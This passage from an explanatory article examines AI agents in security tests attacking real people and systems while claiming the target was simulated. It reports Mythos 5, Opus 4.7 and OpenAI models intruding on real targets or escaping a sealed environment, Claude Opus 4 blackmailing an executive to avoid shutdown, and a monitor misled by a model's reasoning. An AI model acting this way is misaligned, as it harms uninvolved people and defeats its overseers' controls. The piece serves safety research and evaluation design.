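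The two investigations' findings seem to conflict on whether a warning helps. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the share of replays in which it attacked dropped from 83% to 13%. It isn't clear why the results differ, but the timing of a warning matters. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in only 2% of Anthropic's replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

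Newer models did better in these investigations too, but the two organisations interpret the improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

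Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models were involved in a case much like Opus 4.7's. They were also in a test by Irregular that unintentionally gave them internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

### How sure would an agent have to be?

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation. Completing the task is worth 1, and attacking a real organisation costs 10,000. If the agent stops, it gains and loses nothing. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

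$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = -99.01,$$

so it should stop. In general, if $p$ is the probability that the target is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p) \times 1 > p \times 10{,}000, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{10{,}001}.$$

The agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but even if the harm were only 100, an agent that was 99% sure would do slightly better by stopping.

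When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real, it answered 5%. Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, and it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. The lower estimate made continuing sound more reasonable, but with the payoffs above, the expected value of continuing is about −499 at 5% and −99 at 1%, so the agent should have stopped in either case.

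At the start of a test, an agent might be 99.99% sure that it is in a simulation. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. If an agent used that rate as its starting estimate of the probability that its targets are real, the expected harm from an attack would be $10{,}000/23{,}500 \approx 0.43$, less than the value of success. If it then found something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the probability would rise to about one in 2,350 and the expected harm to 4.3. The agent should then stop, and Mythos 5 saw far more evidence than that.

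The calculation also assumes that the agent's probability is accurate. If an agent says it is 99.99% sure but is wrong once in every hundred such cases, its average result is still −99. An agent that grows more confident as it gets further into an attack is a poor source for such a precise estimate.

Finally, the relevant probability is that of harming somebody who hasn't agreed to take part. Opus 4.7 was fairly sure that its target was real but attacked anyway because it assumed it had permission.

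### Behaving worse when the scenario seems real

Persuading models that everything is real may not solve the problem. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, researchers had Claude Opus 4 manage email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked it to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

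The 2026 replications showed the opposite pattern, with severe harm only when the model said something was fake. The settings may explain the difference. In the email scenario, a model that suspects a test may conclude that somebody is judging its conduct. In a hacking exercise, attacking is the assignment, so "this is a simulation" works as an excuse. Both patterns are correlations, and a model already inclined to attack may say its target is simulated to justify the attack, as the replays of Mythos 5 suggest. A rule that depends on what the model says about its environment could therefore fail whether the model calls it real or simulated.

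### Permission that doesn't depend on the agent's belief

Telling an agent that its actions cannot have real consequences in effect approves every action in advance, on the condition that the claim is true, which the agent has to check for itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the description is false, the agent has to work out what follows. The instruction applies whether or not the agent has access, although the scope reminders show that an instruction's influence can fade within a few turns.

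Giving a model a way to end a broken task also helps. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could do this without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay that started from the point where its target had shut down. The early Opus 4.6 had no working way to end its task, and it went on to attack an outside system.

An approval test outside the agent, like the one in Dejavu, is independent of the agent's judgement only if it doesn't adopt the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

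Anthropic also tested a filter from its programming tools that checks each action before it happens. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed.

The most direct protection is to limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic now asks testers to use sealed environments by default and to check that they are sealed before each evaluation, and AISI is adding finer controls on network access. These limits work whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings, as long as the agent can't break them. The OpenAI models whose escape prompted Anthropic's review got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.
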